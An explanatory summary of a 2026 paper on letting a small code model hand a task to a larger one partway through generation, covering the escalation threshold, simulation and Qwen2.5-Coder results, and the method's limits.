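Waiting for a finished answer wastes computation if the first model was never going to succeed. In August 2026, Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proposed that a small model hand over while it is still writing, as soon as its estimated chance of success falls too low. The threshold allows for the stronger model's own mistakes. If the stronger model succeeds with probability q, and the small model has almost finished, the rule is:

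escalate if p < q − (cost of escalating / cost of an error)

With costs of 10 and 2 and a q of 90%, the threshold is 70% rather than 80%. Handing over early in the answer saves the small model's remaining computation, but waiting gives more evidence about whether the small model will succeed. In a simulation, a rule that ignored the value of this evidence handed over 62% of tasks after a single token. Its final accuracy was 93.4%, compared with 96.0% for a rule that accounted for that value, and its computing cost was higher.

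Shaikh tested a simpler version, with one fixed threshold, on 257 short Python tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B solved 62.3% of them and the 7B version solved 80.9%. The larger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks the smaller one failed (56%). For a task the smaller model is likely to fail, q should therefore be well below the larger model's average. Using the average would hand over too many tasks that neither model can solve. Even a perfect gate would have solved only 83.3% of the tasks.

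The forecast came from the small model's uncertainty about each next token. Its AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end, so an earlier handover relies on a worse forecast, though it saves more computation. With a threshold of 50%, the system handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer, and solved 74.7%. It generated 2% fewer tokens in total than the small model working alone. Reaching 75% by letting the small model finish every answer and then handing over the least confident ones took 41% more tokens than the small model alone.

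These counts treat tokens from the two models as equal, although a token from the larger model takes four to five times as much computation, so the real saving is probably smaller. The forecast also can't catch confident mistakes. In the simulation, when 30% of the failures looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system asked for help less often.

The full proposal would also pass the small model's partial work to the larger one as text. In the Python test, the larger model attempted every task from scratch, so the results don't show whether the partial work would help it or make it more likely to repeat the same mistake, as the wrong drafts did in the experiments on contextual drag.
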